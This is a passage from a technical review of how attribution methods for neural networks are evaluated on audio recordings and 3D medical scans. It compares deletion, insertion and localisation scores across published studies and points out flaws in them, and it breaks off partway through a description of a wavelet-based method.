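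Vielhaben and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that had to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal of 2,560 samples with very little noise. The relevance was spread over the whole waveform but concentrated on the right frequencies. Gradient × input and integrated gradients placed 94% of their positive attribution on those frequencies, compared with 51% for sensitivity, which uses the gradient without the input. In a spectrogram with windows of 256 samples, the 94% fell to 36% while sensitivity stayed at 51%, because short windows can't separate similar frequencies. With windows of 1,280 samples, gradient × input was ahead again at 80%.

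Insertion and deletion tests were also run on a network that recognises spoken digits from waveforms. Each table cell gives the insertion score (higher is better) and then the deletion score (lower is better).

| Method | Waveform | Frequencies | Spectrogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.73 / 0.28 | 0.66 / 0.28 | 0.69 / 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.67 / 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 / 0.37 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.58 / 0.33 |
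| Sensitivity | 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.36 / 0.59 |

Sensitivity ranks second by insertion score on the waveform but last in the other two representations. This contradicts the statement by Vielhaben and colleagues that the methods keep the same order in every representation on both scores. Their curves use a square-root scale on the horizontal axis, so the first 1% of changes takes up 10% of the axis. This scale gives more weight to the top-ranked features and makes the scores not comparable with ordinary insertion and deletion scores.

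### Scores for the sound that is kept

Audio papers often use the map as a volume control instead of a ranking. They multiply each element by a mask M with values between 0 and 1, and run the network on the result. Let p be the class's output for the original recording, p_in its output for the kept sound, and p_out its output for the remainder, which uses 1 − M. Paissan and colleagues report five scores of this kind:

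- Input fidelity is the share of recordings for which the kept sound gets the same predicted class as the original.
- Faithfulness on spectra is the average of p − p_out. It rewards masks whose removal hurts the class.
- Average drop is the average of max(0, p − p_in)/p, in per cent. Lower is better, and it rewards keeping enough to preserve confidence.
- Average increase is the percentage of recordings for which p_in is higher than p.
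- Average gain is the average of max(0, p_in − p)/(1 − p), in per cent.

Suppose masking changes one recording's probability from 0.8 to 0.6 and another's from 0.5 to 0.7. The average drop is 12.5%, the average increase 50% and the average gain 20%. The last two scores favor masks that make the network more confident, for example by removing a competing noise. Higher confidence may be useful, but a map can be faithful to the original decision without producing it. Average increase also counts a tiny rise as much as a large one. Average gain depends on the starting point, so a rise of 0.005 counts as 50% from 0.99 but only 1% from 0.5.

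A control in the same paper shows a more basic weakness in the first three scores. Paissan and colleagues, who developed L-MAC, mixed speech into ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds in 50 classes, and included a mask that keeps everything.

| Mask | Average mask value | Input fidelity | Average drop | Average increase | Average gain | Faithfulness on spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
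| L-MAC | 0.05 | 0.83 | 2.73 | 70.75 | 39.64 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.73 | 13.49 | 20.37 | 2.63 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.25 | 25.70 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Saliency | 0.02 | 0.11 | 26.00 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A mask that keeps everything gets the best result on three of the five scores. The poor results for saliency and integrated gradients are hard to interpret, because their masks turn nearly the whole recording down to almost nothing. A few extreme peaks in a map can cause this even if the map ranks the elements well. Comparing methods at the same share of kept elements would separate the quality of the ranking from the effect of the peaks.

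L-MAC scores better than Grad-CAM while keeping less than a quarter as much of the sound, so mask size doesn't explain its lead. But L-MAC trains a separate network to select sound that preserves the classifier's prediction, so that the remaining sound no longer supports it. As with Ra-NEM on images, good scores are therefore weaker evidence about what the classifier used in the intact recording.

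Speech recognition has no single class to track, so *Listening with Attention* (2026) measures how the transcript's accuracy changes as short frames of audio are removed or restored. It treats the resulting curves as proxy evidence rather than proof.

### Spoken digits and the pitch of the voice

The first main audio experiment used AudioMNIST, which Becker and colleagues created in 2018. Sixty people said each digit from 0 to 9 fifty times, giving 30,000 recordings. The researchers trained one type of network on spectrograms and another on waveforms of 8,000 samples, to recognise either the digit or the speaker's sex. Accuracies ranged from 91.7 to 95.9%. The researchers used LRP to produce the attribution maps.

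Researchers already know one feature that helps identify a speaker's sex, the fundamental frequency of the voice. It is about 85 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women. The LRP maps for the spectrogram network put most of the relevance at low frequencies, which suggested that the network used this difference. Becker and colleagues then stretched or compressed the frequency axis by a factor of 1.5 or 0.66, so that each voice roughly matched the pitch of the opposite sex. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

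This is strong evidence that the network relies on where frequencies lie. It is weaker evidence that the maps are accurate, because anyone who knows about voices could have proposed the same experiment without them. Scaling also moves every frequency in the recording, including those with low scores in the maps.

Setting 1% of the samples to zero lowered the waveform network's accuracy on digits from 92.5% to 77% when LRP chose the samples, to 85% when the loudest samples were chosen, and to 92% when the samples were random. Picking loud samples therefore accounts for about half of LRP's effect, which a comparison with random samples alone would not have shown. Any method that multiplies by the input needs the loudest-samples comparison on waveforms, because it favours loud samples, and zeroing those creates the loudest clicks.

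### Deepfake detection and partly faked speech

Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, compared four attribution methods on Wav2Vec2-AASIST, a detector that takes waveforms as input. The four included DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, which approximate Shapley values, and their own method, GATR, which combines the detector's attention weights with gradients. They measured the detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it misclassifies real and fake speech at the same rate, as 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019, a standard set of real and faked speech, and 10.8% on more realistic recordings.

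The removal test replaced between 10 and 90% of the samples with Gaussian noise, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the area under the curve of error rates, where a larger area is better. The reverse test started with the lowest-scoring samples, so a smaller area is better. Noise was chosen because the detector's training had included it.

They also used PartialSpoof, a set of recordings in which some stretches are real and others fake. The last two columns show how well the maps located the fake stretches in these recordings, and the other columns show results for ASVspoof 2019.

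| Method | Noise on highest (higher is better) | Noise on lowest (lower is better) | Average gain | Input fidelity | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 7.14 | 34.18 | 0.945 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 6.72 | 35.15 | 0.959 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.44 | 10.64 | 32.79 | 0.882 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GATR | 14.56 | 2.22 | 32.09 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

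GradientSHAP performs far better than the other methods when noise replaces the highest-scoring samples, but worst at locating the fake speech. Part of its lead in the noise test may come from scoring individual samples, while Grad-CAM and GATR stretch coarse scores to the length of the waveform. Replacing a tenth of the samples with noise disturbs the whole recording if they are scattered, but leaves the rest intact if they are clustered together. The study doesn't report results for a random ordering, which would have shown how much this matters.

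The location results are also weaker than they look. Grinberg and colleagues write that every method except GradientSHAP gave high importance to the fake stretches. They base this on how far the average score in the fake and real stretches lies above or below the overall average. These two deviations must cancel when weighted by duration, so their ratio of 1 to 0.70 implies that about 41% of the audio is fake. An uninformative map would therefore have a mass accuracy of roughly 0.41, and the best method reaches 0.45. Only GATR's rank accuracy of 0.51 is clearly above chance.

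Even that doesn't show which map is most faithful. The labels mark which stretches are fake, but the detector may respond only to the joins between real and fake speech, or to one artefact within a long fake stretch.

### Finding sound events in time

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino et al., 2025) uses tasks in which the evidence has a known position. One network detects the word "little" in speech with 82% accuracy. AST detects speech, music or dogs in AudioSet clips. A third network counts the kick drums in a sequence of ten drum hits with 97% accuracy.

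They divided each recording into segments of 100 milliseconds and masked different combinations of them with zeros or noise in 3,000 copies. They then fitted a simpler model to predict the network's output from which segments were masked. This model was either a linear model similar to LIME, a version of KernelSHAP, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The benchmark doesn't include gradient methods, though its score works for any map over time. The score is the probability that a random segment inside the event ranks above a random one outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

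The random forest did best on every task, with masked segments replaced by noise for the drums and by zeros for the AudioSet clips. For the word "little", all the methods scored close to 1. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the network needs the whole word to recognise it. This is possible, but a 0.3-second word contains at most three segments, and many of their masks covered several segments at once.

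Faithfulness scores that don't use known positions can be misleading because they can reward suppressor variables. The benchmark tested one such score, which masks the top 1 to 50% of segments and measures the drop in output. Its results didn't track the location results. On the drum task, KernelSHAP ranked first on this score and last on the location score.

The location score is probably right about the drums, because kicks occur at random positions and the network could hardly count them so accurately without detecting them. Labelling the full length of each kick penalised maps that marked only its loud beginning, but cutting the labels to the first 0.25 seconds raised the scores without changing the ranking. However, the network also has to recognise that other hits are not kicks, so masking a snare drum may change the count. If it does, marking that snare would raise a map's faithfulness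 score but lower its location score. The disagreement between the scores therefore shows that one can't replace the other, but not that the faithfulness score is wrong about the network.

Two studies from 2026 also use known event times. *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026) combines them with a deletion test. Deletion scores on its two tasks were 0.605 and 0.507, compared with 0.719 and 0.689 for random order. Physicians had marked the events, and 80% and 67% of the attribution fell inside them. For normal breaths, however, the occlusion maps showed most of the effect in frequencies that an earlier filter had almost completely removed. The network may use the faint signal left at those frequencies, or it may be reacting to the values that replace it during occlusion.

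*TRACE* (2026) tests models that answer yes-or-no questions about a recording. It computes attributions for the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, with the sign set so that positive scores always support the answer given. The signed scores can show when the right sound pushes a model toward the wrong answer. A location score based on absolute values would count that case as a success.

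### Frequency bands in machine sounds

In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) applied the test to frequency instead of time. Their network scores how abnormal each recording of a machine sounds. The data covers 14 machine types, including fans, valves and toy trains, with 200 test recordings each. They split the spectrogram into five 1,600 Hz bands, set one band at a time to zero, and measured how much the output changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the average attribution in each band.

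| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest machine | Highest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

Occlusion has a built-in advantage here because the test works the same way but with larger patches, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge. It still came first on only 9 of the 14 machines.

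They made all scores non-negative before averaging the maps, which may have put the gradient methods at a further disadvantage. If a linear model has scores of 5 and −5 in one band and 2 and 1 in another, removing the first band changes nothing and removing the second lowers the output by 3. Absolute values would still rank the first band higher, so a correct map would fail the test.

There are two other reasons for caution. The description of the framework includes retraining the network without each band, but the formula for the change in output includes only masking the input. If the researchers retrained the network, the changes in output partly reflect differences between networks, as in ROAR. The p-values are also inconsistent. A correlation of 0.595 has a p-value of 0.861 and one of 0.090 has a p-value of 0.000, even though each machine type has the same number of test recordings.

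No gradient-based method was best in all the audio experiments. Grad-CAM was well ahead of integrated gradients in Paissan and colleagues' results and level with it on machine sounds, but Grad-CAM came last in the deepfake study when noise replaced the highest-scoring samples. SmoothGrad did poorly on machine sounds and in most of Paissan and colleagues' comparisons. The studies differ in network, representation, replacement and score all at once, so it isn't possible to tell which of these causes the conflicting results.

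Paissan and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's maps barely changed when they randomised the network's layers, although the method had passed this check on images. They measured similarity with SSIM, which favours noisy maps over smooth ones, so this is weak evidence against Grad-CAM.

### Listening to the explanation

Audio allows a check that images don't: people can listen to what a mask keeps if it is applied to a spectrogram that retains its phase. If a network classifies a recording as a dog and the kept sound is a clear bark, the explanation is convincing, but this alone shows only that it is plausible. The listener can recognise the bark even if the network relied on a hum in the background.

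Paissan and colleagues found that listeners preferred explanations that preserved less of the network's decision. Fifteen people rated from 0 to 100 how well the kept sound matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class, and were asked to consider sound quality too. Fine-tuning L-MAC for better audio raised its average rating from 59.1 to 63.7 on one set of recordings and from 64.0 to 67.2 on another. In the tests on mixtures of two sounds, the same fine-tuning lowered input fidelity from 0.81 to 0.74 and raised the average drop from 4.8% to 8.1%.

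The kept sound becomes evidence about the network when we also run it through the network. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) looks for a minimal set of frequencies that, turned back into sound, still gets the original class. Such a set is sufficient, however strange it sounds to a person. But *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026) points out that a recording probably has several sufficient sets, so finding one doesn't show that the network relied on it in the full recording. Both papers therefore also define sets that are both sufficient and necessary, where necessary means that filtering the set out of the recording changes the class. This test is stricter, although the filtered recording may again be unlike anything in the training data.

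Listening is still useful for forming hypotheses. Grinberg and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers examined heatmaps, listened to 100 random samples per type of fake, and suggested that the artefacts may lie in vowels. Grinberg's team tested this on whole data sets using GATR's maps. The pattern held on ASVspoof 2019, where unstressed vowels ranked highest among the speech sounds and consonants came second. It held only partly on the more realistic recordings, where all types of vowel were about equally important and consonants came last.

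## Running the tests on 3D volumes

Most of the 3D volumes on which researchers test attribution maps are CT and MRI scans. A CT voxel records how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays, on a fixed scale where air is about −1,000 and water is 0. MRI has no such scale because brightness depends on the scanner and its settings, so researchers often standardise the scans to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Setting a voxel to zero therefore gives it the value of water in a raw CT scan, the value of air in a CT scan rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the average brightness in a standardised MRI scan.

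The formulas for deletion, insertion and localisation scores also work for volumes. But settings that work for photographs can make the scores useless, because much of a scan is empty and the part that matters can be tiny.

### Chunks, patches and replacement values

Doubling the side length of a volume multiplies the number of voxels by eight. A cube with 28 voxels per side has 21,952 voxels, and one with 256 per side has 16.8 million. If an evaluator removes 50 voxels at a time, a deletion curve takes 440 runs of the network for the small cube and about 336,000 for the large one.

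Larger chunks save time but can hide how precisely a map locates a small lesion. Suppose a scan has 128 voxels a side and contains a round lesion 10 voxels across. The lesion is about 520 voxels, or 0.025% of the scan. A first step of 5% removes about 105,000 voxels, 200 times as many, so a map that marks exactly the lesion and one that marks a huge area around it can get the same score. One solution is to start with a chunk about the size of the smallest structure of interest and double the total removed at each step. Going from 500 voxels to the whole scan this way takes 14 runs. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, since the first 500 voxels would otherwise take up 0.025% of it. The results can't be compared with ordinary deletion scores, which is also true of results on the square-root axis that Vielhaben and colleagues used for audio.

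The lesion's size also limits the mass accuracy Grad-CAM can reach. If the network shrinks each side of this scan by a factor of 16, the map has 8 by 8 by 8 scores, and each covers 4,096 voxels. Even if Grad-CAM puts all its attribution in the one cell that contains the lesion, its mass accuracy is only 0.13, although that is about 500 times the chance level. *Visual Explanations From Deep 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2018) describes 3D Grad-CAM maps as blurry because their grid is so coarse. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its map may not show which regions the whole network relies on.

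Empty space causes a different error. Suppose the body fills 40% of a scan, the background is zero, and the output falls linearly to zero as zeros replace the body voxels. A random order has a deletion score of 0.5. An order that removes the body first, but is otherwise random, scores 0.2 because removing the background afterwards changes nothing. Absolute gradient × input scores get this advantage whatever the network has learned. Evaluators should therefore rank only the voxels inside the body and use random orderings of those voxels as the control.

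It also makes sense to remove cubes instead of single voxels. A voxel has 26 neighbours, compared with 8 for a pixel, so a network can probably reconstruct a missing voxel even more easily. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports a related problem with 2D medical images, where one version of its method had a worse deletion score than most competitors. It attributes this to finely detailed maps removing scattered pixels, which damages the image less coherently than removing one blob. Averaging every map over the same cubes makes the comparison between methods fairer. The cubes should be no larger than the smallest lesion of interest and are best defined in millimetres. If the slices are 5 mm apart and the pixels 1 mm wide, a 10 mm cube is 10 by 10 by 2 voxels.

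The replacement value should lie within the range of the scan and differ from the background. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* that zero can stand for non-brain tissue or a scanning fault in brain MRI, which makes it a poor choice for such scans. Better choices are the average of the tissue around the cube and values drawn at random from elsewhere in the same body. None of these is neutral, so the advice to test several still applies. With a transformer, attention masking removes the need for a replacement value.

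Point clouds from laser scanners are also three-dimensional, but they are unordered lists of points that get sparser with distance. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) therefore removes points in groups, one for each small cube of space.

### The LATEC benchmark

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran the first large comparison of attribution methods on volumes, as part of the LATEC benchmark. They tested 17 methods with three types of network on three data sets from MedMNIST3D, whose volumes measured 28 voxels a side. OrganMNIST3D contains organs from CT scans in 11 classes. AdrenalMNIST3D and VesselMNIST3D contain shapes of adrenal glands and brain vessels, with two classes each, so each voxel is either inside or outside the shape. The networks' accuracy was about 0.80 on the adrenal glands, 0.81 to 0.91 on the organs and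 0.89 to 0.94 on the vessels.

Most gradient formulas needed no change. For Grad-CAM, Klein and colleagues averaged the gradients over three dimensions and enlarged the map by copying the nearest score. Occlusion covered cubes of 7 voxels a side, moving 4 voxels at a time. LIME and KernelSHAP treated 64 such cubes as the features and estimated their importance from only 10 altered copies of each scan. That is very few for 64 unknowns, which may help explain why both methods did badly on tests of the maps' stability.

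The tests changed as follows:

- Deletion and insertion handled 50 voxels per step.
- A test that removes whole regions used cubes of 4 voxels a side. It stopped after 20 cubes, or 5.8% of the volume.
- Insertion started from noise instead of a blurred copy.
- ROAD also used noise. This takes away its main feature, since Rong and colleagues designed it to fill gaps from neighbouring pixels.
- A test that removes segments of similar voxels used a 3D segmentation algorithm. On AdrenalMNIST3D it found only two segments, the gland and the background, so the test could hardly tell one map from another.

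With two classes, the probability also tends to settle at 0.5 instead of zero as the volume disappears. Klein and colleagues therefore warn against comparing areas under the curve between tasks with different numbers of classes.

The methods were ranked on each of 11 measures of faithfulness, computed for 50 volumes from each data set. The table shows some of the ranks, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. Pixel flipping is a deletion test that sets 56 voxels to black at each step.

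| Method | Pixel flipping | Insertion | Mean rank, all 11 measures | Mean rank, 8 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 4 | 15 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6 | 14 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 9 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| DeepLift | 2 | 7 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 13 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Gradient | 15 | 10 | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 17 | 16 | 12.8 | 14.6 |

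The last column leaves out three correlation-based measures because they seem faulty. All three put the 17 methods in the same order, and 12 of the methods appear in that order in the benchmark's list. This would happen if the scores were tied and the software broke the ties by position. Without these measures, DeepLift and expected gradients overtake gradient × input.

The four best methods in pixel flipping all multiply by the difference between the input and a reference, and all four rank much lower in insertion. On photographs, the same four rank between 4th and 10th in pixel flipping and between 1st and 8th in insertion, so they have no such advantage in pixel flipping. The empty background is a likely reason, because it is black and pixel flipping therefore rewards any map that leaves it until last. The switch from blur to noise in the insertion test may also have contributed.

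Grad-CAM's mean rank was 8.0 on photographs, and Klein and colleagues advise against using it on volumes. They blame the networks' internal representations and the enlargement of the maps, which look blocky. Copying the nearest score makes the maps blockier than blending neighbouring scores would, though blending wouldn't add information about the network. A grid with very few cells is a handicap in nearly all of these tests, so the results are good evidence against Grad-CAM for tiny volumes but weaker evidence against it for a scan with 256 voxels a side, where the same network would produce a much finer grid. Klein and colleagues also examine how much their measures disagree, which matters for anyone who wants to combine them.

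### Seven methods on breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods on 1,022 single-breast scans, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their network treats a scan as a stack of 2D slices. A vision transformer processes each slice, and a second transformer combines the results into one prediction.

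Two of the methods use only attention weights, which determine how much information passes between patches. Last-layer attention uses the weights from the final layer, and attention rollout combines those from all layers. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention weights with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM, which averages the gradients before multiplying them by the activations, and HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient.

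The deletion test removed patches in steps of 5%, with four kinds of removal. On the standardised scans, "black" was a value of −10 and "white" a value of 10, both outside the range of every test scan. The third replacement was the lowest value in the scan, and the fourth kind of removal was attention masking. Lower scores are better:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest value in scan | Attention masking |
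|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats the random order by only 0.008, and the confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, it beats the random order by 0.176. The maps are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who used only black patches would have wrongly concluded that the maps contained almost no information about the network.

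The black scores are all close to 1/3, which suggests that the network gives the same output for every scan with black patches. Poolpol and colleagues averaged the scores over the three classes, and the three probabilities in any fixed output average 1/3. The first 5% of black patches was probably enough to produce this fixed output, no matter which patches they were.

The weak separation seems to come mainly from replacement values that no scan contains. The researchers attribute it to fixed replacement values in general, but the lowest value in the scan is also fixed, and it gives Grad-CAM a lead of 0.153, almost as large as with attention masking. They call attention masking the most principled option. Convolutional networks can't use it, but they can be tested with the lowest value in the scan instead.

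They also report that the ranking depends strongly on the kind of removal. However, the same two methods come first in every column, and they differ by at most 0.01, well within the confidence intervals. The kind of removal mostly changes how far the methods are from random. GMAR's deletion score with attention masking is also unreliable, because it is 0.412 in one of the paper's tables and about 0.445 in another. The first figure is identical to Grad-SAM's, down to the confidence interval.

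#### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

The two pure attention methods produce a single map per scan, whichever class the evaluator asks about. A deletion test tracks one class, so it favours methods that can target that class. To compare like with like, Poolpol and colleagues also made class-agnostic versions of the other five methods by averaging the maps for the three classes. They used absolute gradients in these versions, so that negative evidence counted too. All scores are for attention masking:

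| Method | Deletion, one class | Deletion, all classes | Insertion, one class | Insertion, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |

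Grad-CAM falls from joint first place to last on deletion, and the attention methods become competitive. The researchers conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from using class information. That seems right, but the drop may exaggerate how large that part is, because the new versions take absolute gradients as well as averaging. Taking absolute gradients changes Grad-CAM's formula even for a single class. Averaging the ordinary maps would have shown how much each step contributed.

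A radiologist who wants to know why the network predicted a malignant lesion needs a class-specific map, so it is fair to credit Grad-CAM for providing one. The class-agnostic comparison is more useful to researchers who want to know whether gradients add anything to attention weights.

#### A network that is often wrong

The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. It was better at separating malignant lesions from the rest, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it missed 47% of the malignant lesions. Poolpol and colleagues argue that these errors don't undermine the study, because a faithful map should reflect how the network works even when the network is wrong.

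The argument is correct as a definition of faithfulness, and it is a good defence of comparing black patches with attention masking. It doesn't show that the ranking of methods would hold for a better network. A weak network may base its predictions on diffuse patterns across the whole breast, which would suit coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, while a strong one might rely on a small lesion. Poolpol and colleagues leave open whether the ranking would generalise. They also don't specify whether the test tracked the correct class or the predicted one. If it tracked the correct class, accuracy would matter too, because many curves would start low.

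### Networks that label every voxel

A segmentation network assigns a class to every voxel, for example "heart" or "rib", so it has millions of outputs instead of one. Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models*, first reduce these to a single number for each class c:

F_c(x) = Σᵢ S_c,i(x) × m_c,i

S_c,i is the logit for class c at voxel i, and m_c,i is 1 if the network assigns that voxel to class c and 0 otherwise. The gradient of F_c with respect to the input gives an ordinary attribution map. During a removal test, the evaluator should keep m fixed at its values for the intact scan. Otherwise F_c could change just because the organ's predicted outline grew or shrank.

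Their faithfulness score resembles μ-fidelity, with random groups of voxels set to zero. The printed formula presumably contains an error, because it adds up the scores of the whole map, which gives the same number for every group and can't correlate with anything. They also measured sensitivity, the average distance between a scan's map and the maps of slightly noisy copies. The network labelled 16 structures in chest CT scans, and the comparison used seven classes, 32 public scans and 127 private ones. KernelSHAP removed either whole organs or cubes of 128 voxels a side.

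| Method | Faithfulness, public scans | Faithfulness, private scans | Sensitivity, public scans (lower is better) | Seconds per map, public scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.383 | 0.411 | 1.130 | 12 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.331 | 0.309 | 0.773 | 209 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.213 | 0.248 | 0.848 | 210 |
| KernelSHAP, organs | 0.158 | 0.040 | 0.346 | 857 |
| KernelSHAP, cubes | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.157 | 4,278 |

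The comparison took about two weeks on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose SmoothGrad for their later work because it was more faithful than integrated gradients and less sensitive to noise than the plain gradient.

Integrated gradients surprisingly did worse than the plain gradient. Its usual reference input is zero, the same value the test used to replace voxels, which should have helped. In LATEC, integrated gradients was far ahead of the gradient in pixel flipping. The two tests remove voxels differently, which may explain the conflict. Removing small random groups leaves a scan nearly intact, while pixel flipping soon destroys the object completely. The gradient at the actual scan should predict the effect of removing small groups well, whereas integrated gradients averages gradients over darkened versions of the scan that don't resemble real ones.

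KernelSHAP's low scores are less informative because it gives every voxel in a cube of 2.1 million voxels the same score, so random groups of voxels spread over the scan get similar totals. Replacing voxels with zeros also affects organs unequally. The researchers rescaled the CT values so that air is near 0, lung tissue about 0.1 and soft tissue about 0.5, so zeros barely change the lungs but make holes in the heart.

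To make the maps readable, Chrabaszcz and colleagues compute the share of absolute attribution that falls in each organ. This is the formula for mass accuracy, but here a low value isn't an error. Most of the attribution for the ribs lay on the ribs, while much of the attribution for the pulmonary vein lay on the surrounding heart and lungs. A network can reasonably use the surroundings to locate a vein, so an evaluator shouldn't treat an organ's outline as the correct answer for a segmentation network's attribution map. Larger organs also receive more attribution by chance, and dividing each share by the organ's share of the voxels would correct for that.

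### Scores for brain regions

Brain researchers usually summarise a map by region. They align each scan with an atlas, a standard brain with labelled regions, apply the same transformation to the map, and compute one score per region. The ranking of regions can depend on whether that score is an average or a total. For example, a region of 100 voxels with an average score of 0.9 has a total of 90, while a region of 10,000 voxels with an average of only 0.1 has a total of 1,000.

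In *Understanding 3D CNN Behavior for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis from Brain PET Scan* (2019), five methods applied to the same network mostly highlighted similar brain regions, but the gradient-based maps were more spread out than the occlusion maps, which concentrated on specific regions. Two later papers measure plausibility. *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022) compares methods by how well their maps match a brain map based on a large review of earlier studies, and integrated gradients matched it best. *A Quantitative Approach for Evaluating Disease Focus and Interpretability of Deep Learning* (2024) compares networks by whether the ten regions with the highest median gradient are relevant to Alzheimer's disease.

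In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) use region scores to test whether a network relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. They trained one network to detect Alzheimer's disease on data in which nearly all the patients were men and nearly all the healthy people were women, a second to detect it on more balanced data, and a third to recognise sex. For each network, they ranked 95 regions by average Grad-CAM score in each scan and took each region's median rank over the test set. The rankings of the first and third networks still had a correlation of 0.89 after accounting for the second network's ranking, which suggests that the first network had learned to use sex.

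This method checks the network and assumes that the attribution method works. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so neighbouring regions can fall in the same cell and get similar ranks for that reason alone. The significance test shuffles the 95 regions as if they were independent, so it probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Achara and colleagues caution that the method needs well-aligned scans.

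Siegel and colleagues tried to create tasks with a known answer without altering the scans. Using about 45,000 brain MRI scans, they trained 3D networks to predict measurements of single regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. The raw measurements wouldn't work because a network can estimate one region's volume from others, so the researchers subtracted the part of each measurement that general patterns in the rest of the brain could predict. When they removed the target region from the scans, networks could no longer predict the corrected value.

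SmoothGrad located the target regions reliably. Grad-CAM often missed them, and LRP marked many unrelated regions. The order reversed on ImageNet photographs, and Siegel and colleagues attribute this to methods having been designed for photographs. Target size may also explain part of the reversal, since a coarse map can cover a dog far better than a caudate nucleus. LRP also did better on large structures such as the fluid-filled ventricles.

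They go too far in arguing that any attribution outside the target region must be a mistake by the method, because the correction can turn the rest of the brain into a suppressor variable. Suppose a person's caudate measures 4.0 cm³ and the rest of the brain predicts 3.8, so the corrected value is 0.2. A network that sees the whole scan can best predict the 0.2 by measuring the caudate, estimating the 3.8 from the other regions, and subtracting it. Removing the caudate would still ruin the prediction, because the other regions alone contain no information about the 0.2. The removal check also blanked out a 20 mm margin around the region, so it can't rule out that the network used evidence just outside the outline.

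This is unlikely to explain all of LRP's marks, since SmoothGrad produced far fewer for the same networks. Comparing networks trained on the target region alone with networks trained on whole scans could help settle the question. If the region-only networks predicted the corrected value less well, the rest of the brain would be contributing, and some of the marks there would be correct.

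## Reading a comparison that covers images, audio and volumes

Few papers test one attribution method on images, sound and volumes together. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) does so for its wavelet attribution method (WAM) and concludes that WAM matches or outperforms existing gradient-based methods on all three. The results in its appendix support this conclusion fairly well for photographs but poorly for sound and volumes. The main table also contains several errors, and the test probably removed different things for WAM than for the other methods.

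### Scores for wavelet coefficients

A wavelet transform describes an input as a set of coefficients, each measuring a pattern at one position and scale. The discrete version splits the input into a half-resolution copy and the details that copy lacks, then splits the copy again, for J levels in total. The simplest case is the average and half-difference of two audio samples, used earlier to describe a waveform (the Haar wavelet, apart from a scaling factor). Reversing the steps recovers the input exactly.

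If z is the array of coefficients and W⁻¹ turns it back into the input, the basic WAM map is saliency computed for coefficients:

WAMᵢ(z) = |∂f(W⁻¹(z))/∂zᵢ|

Kasmi and colleagues tested two smoother variants. WAM-SG averages the signed gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. WAM-IG applies integrated gradients, with reference coefficients z′:

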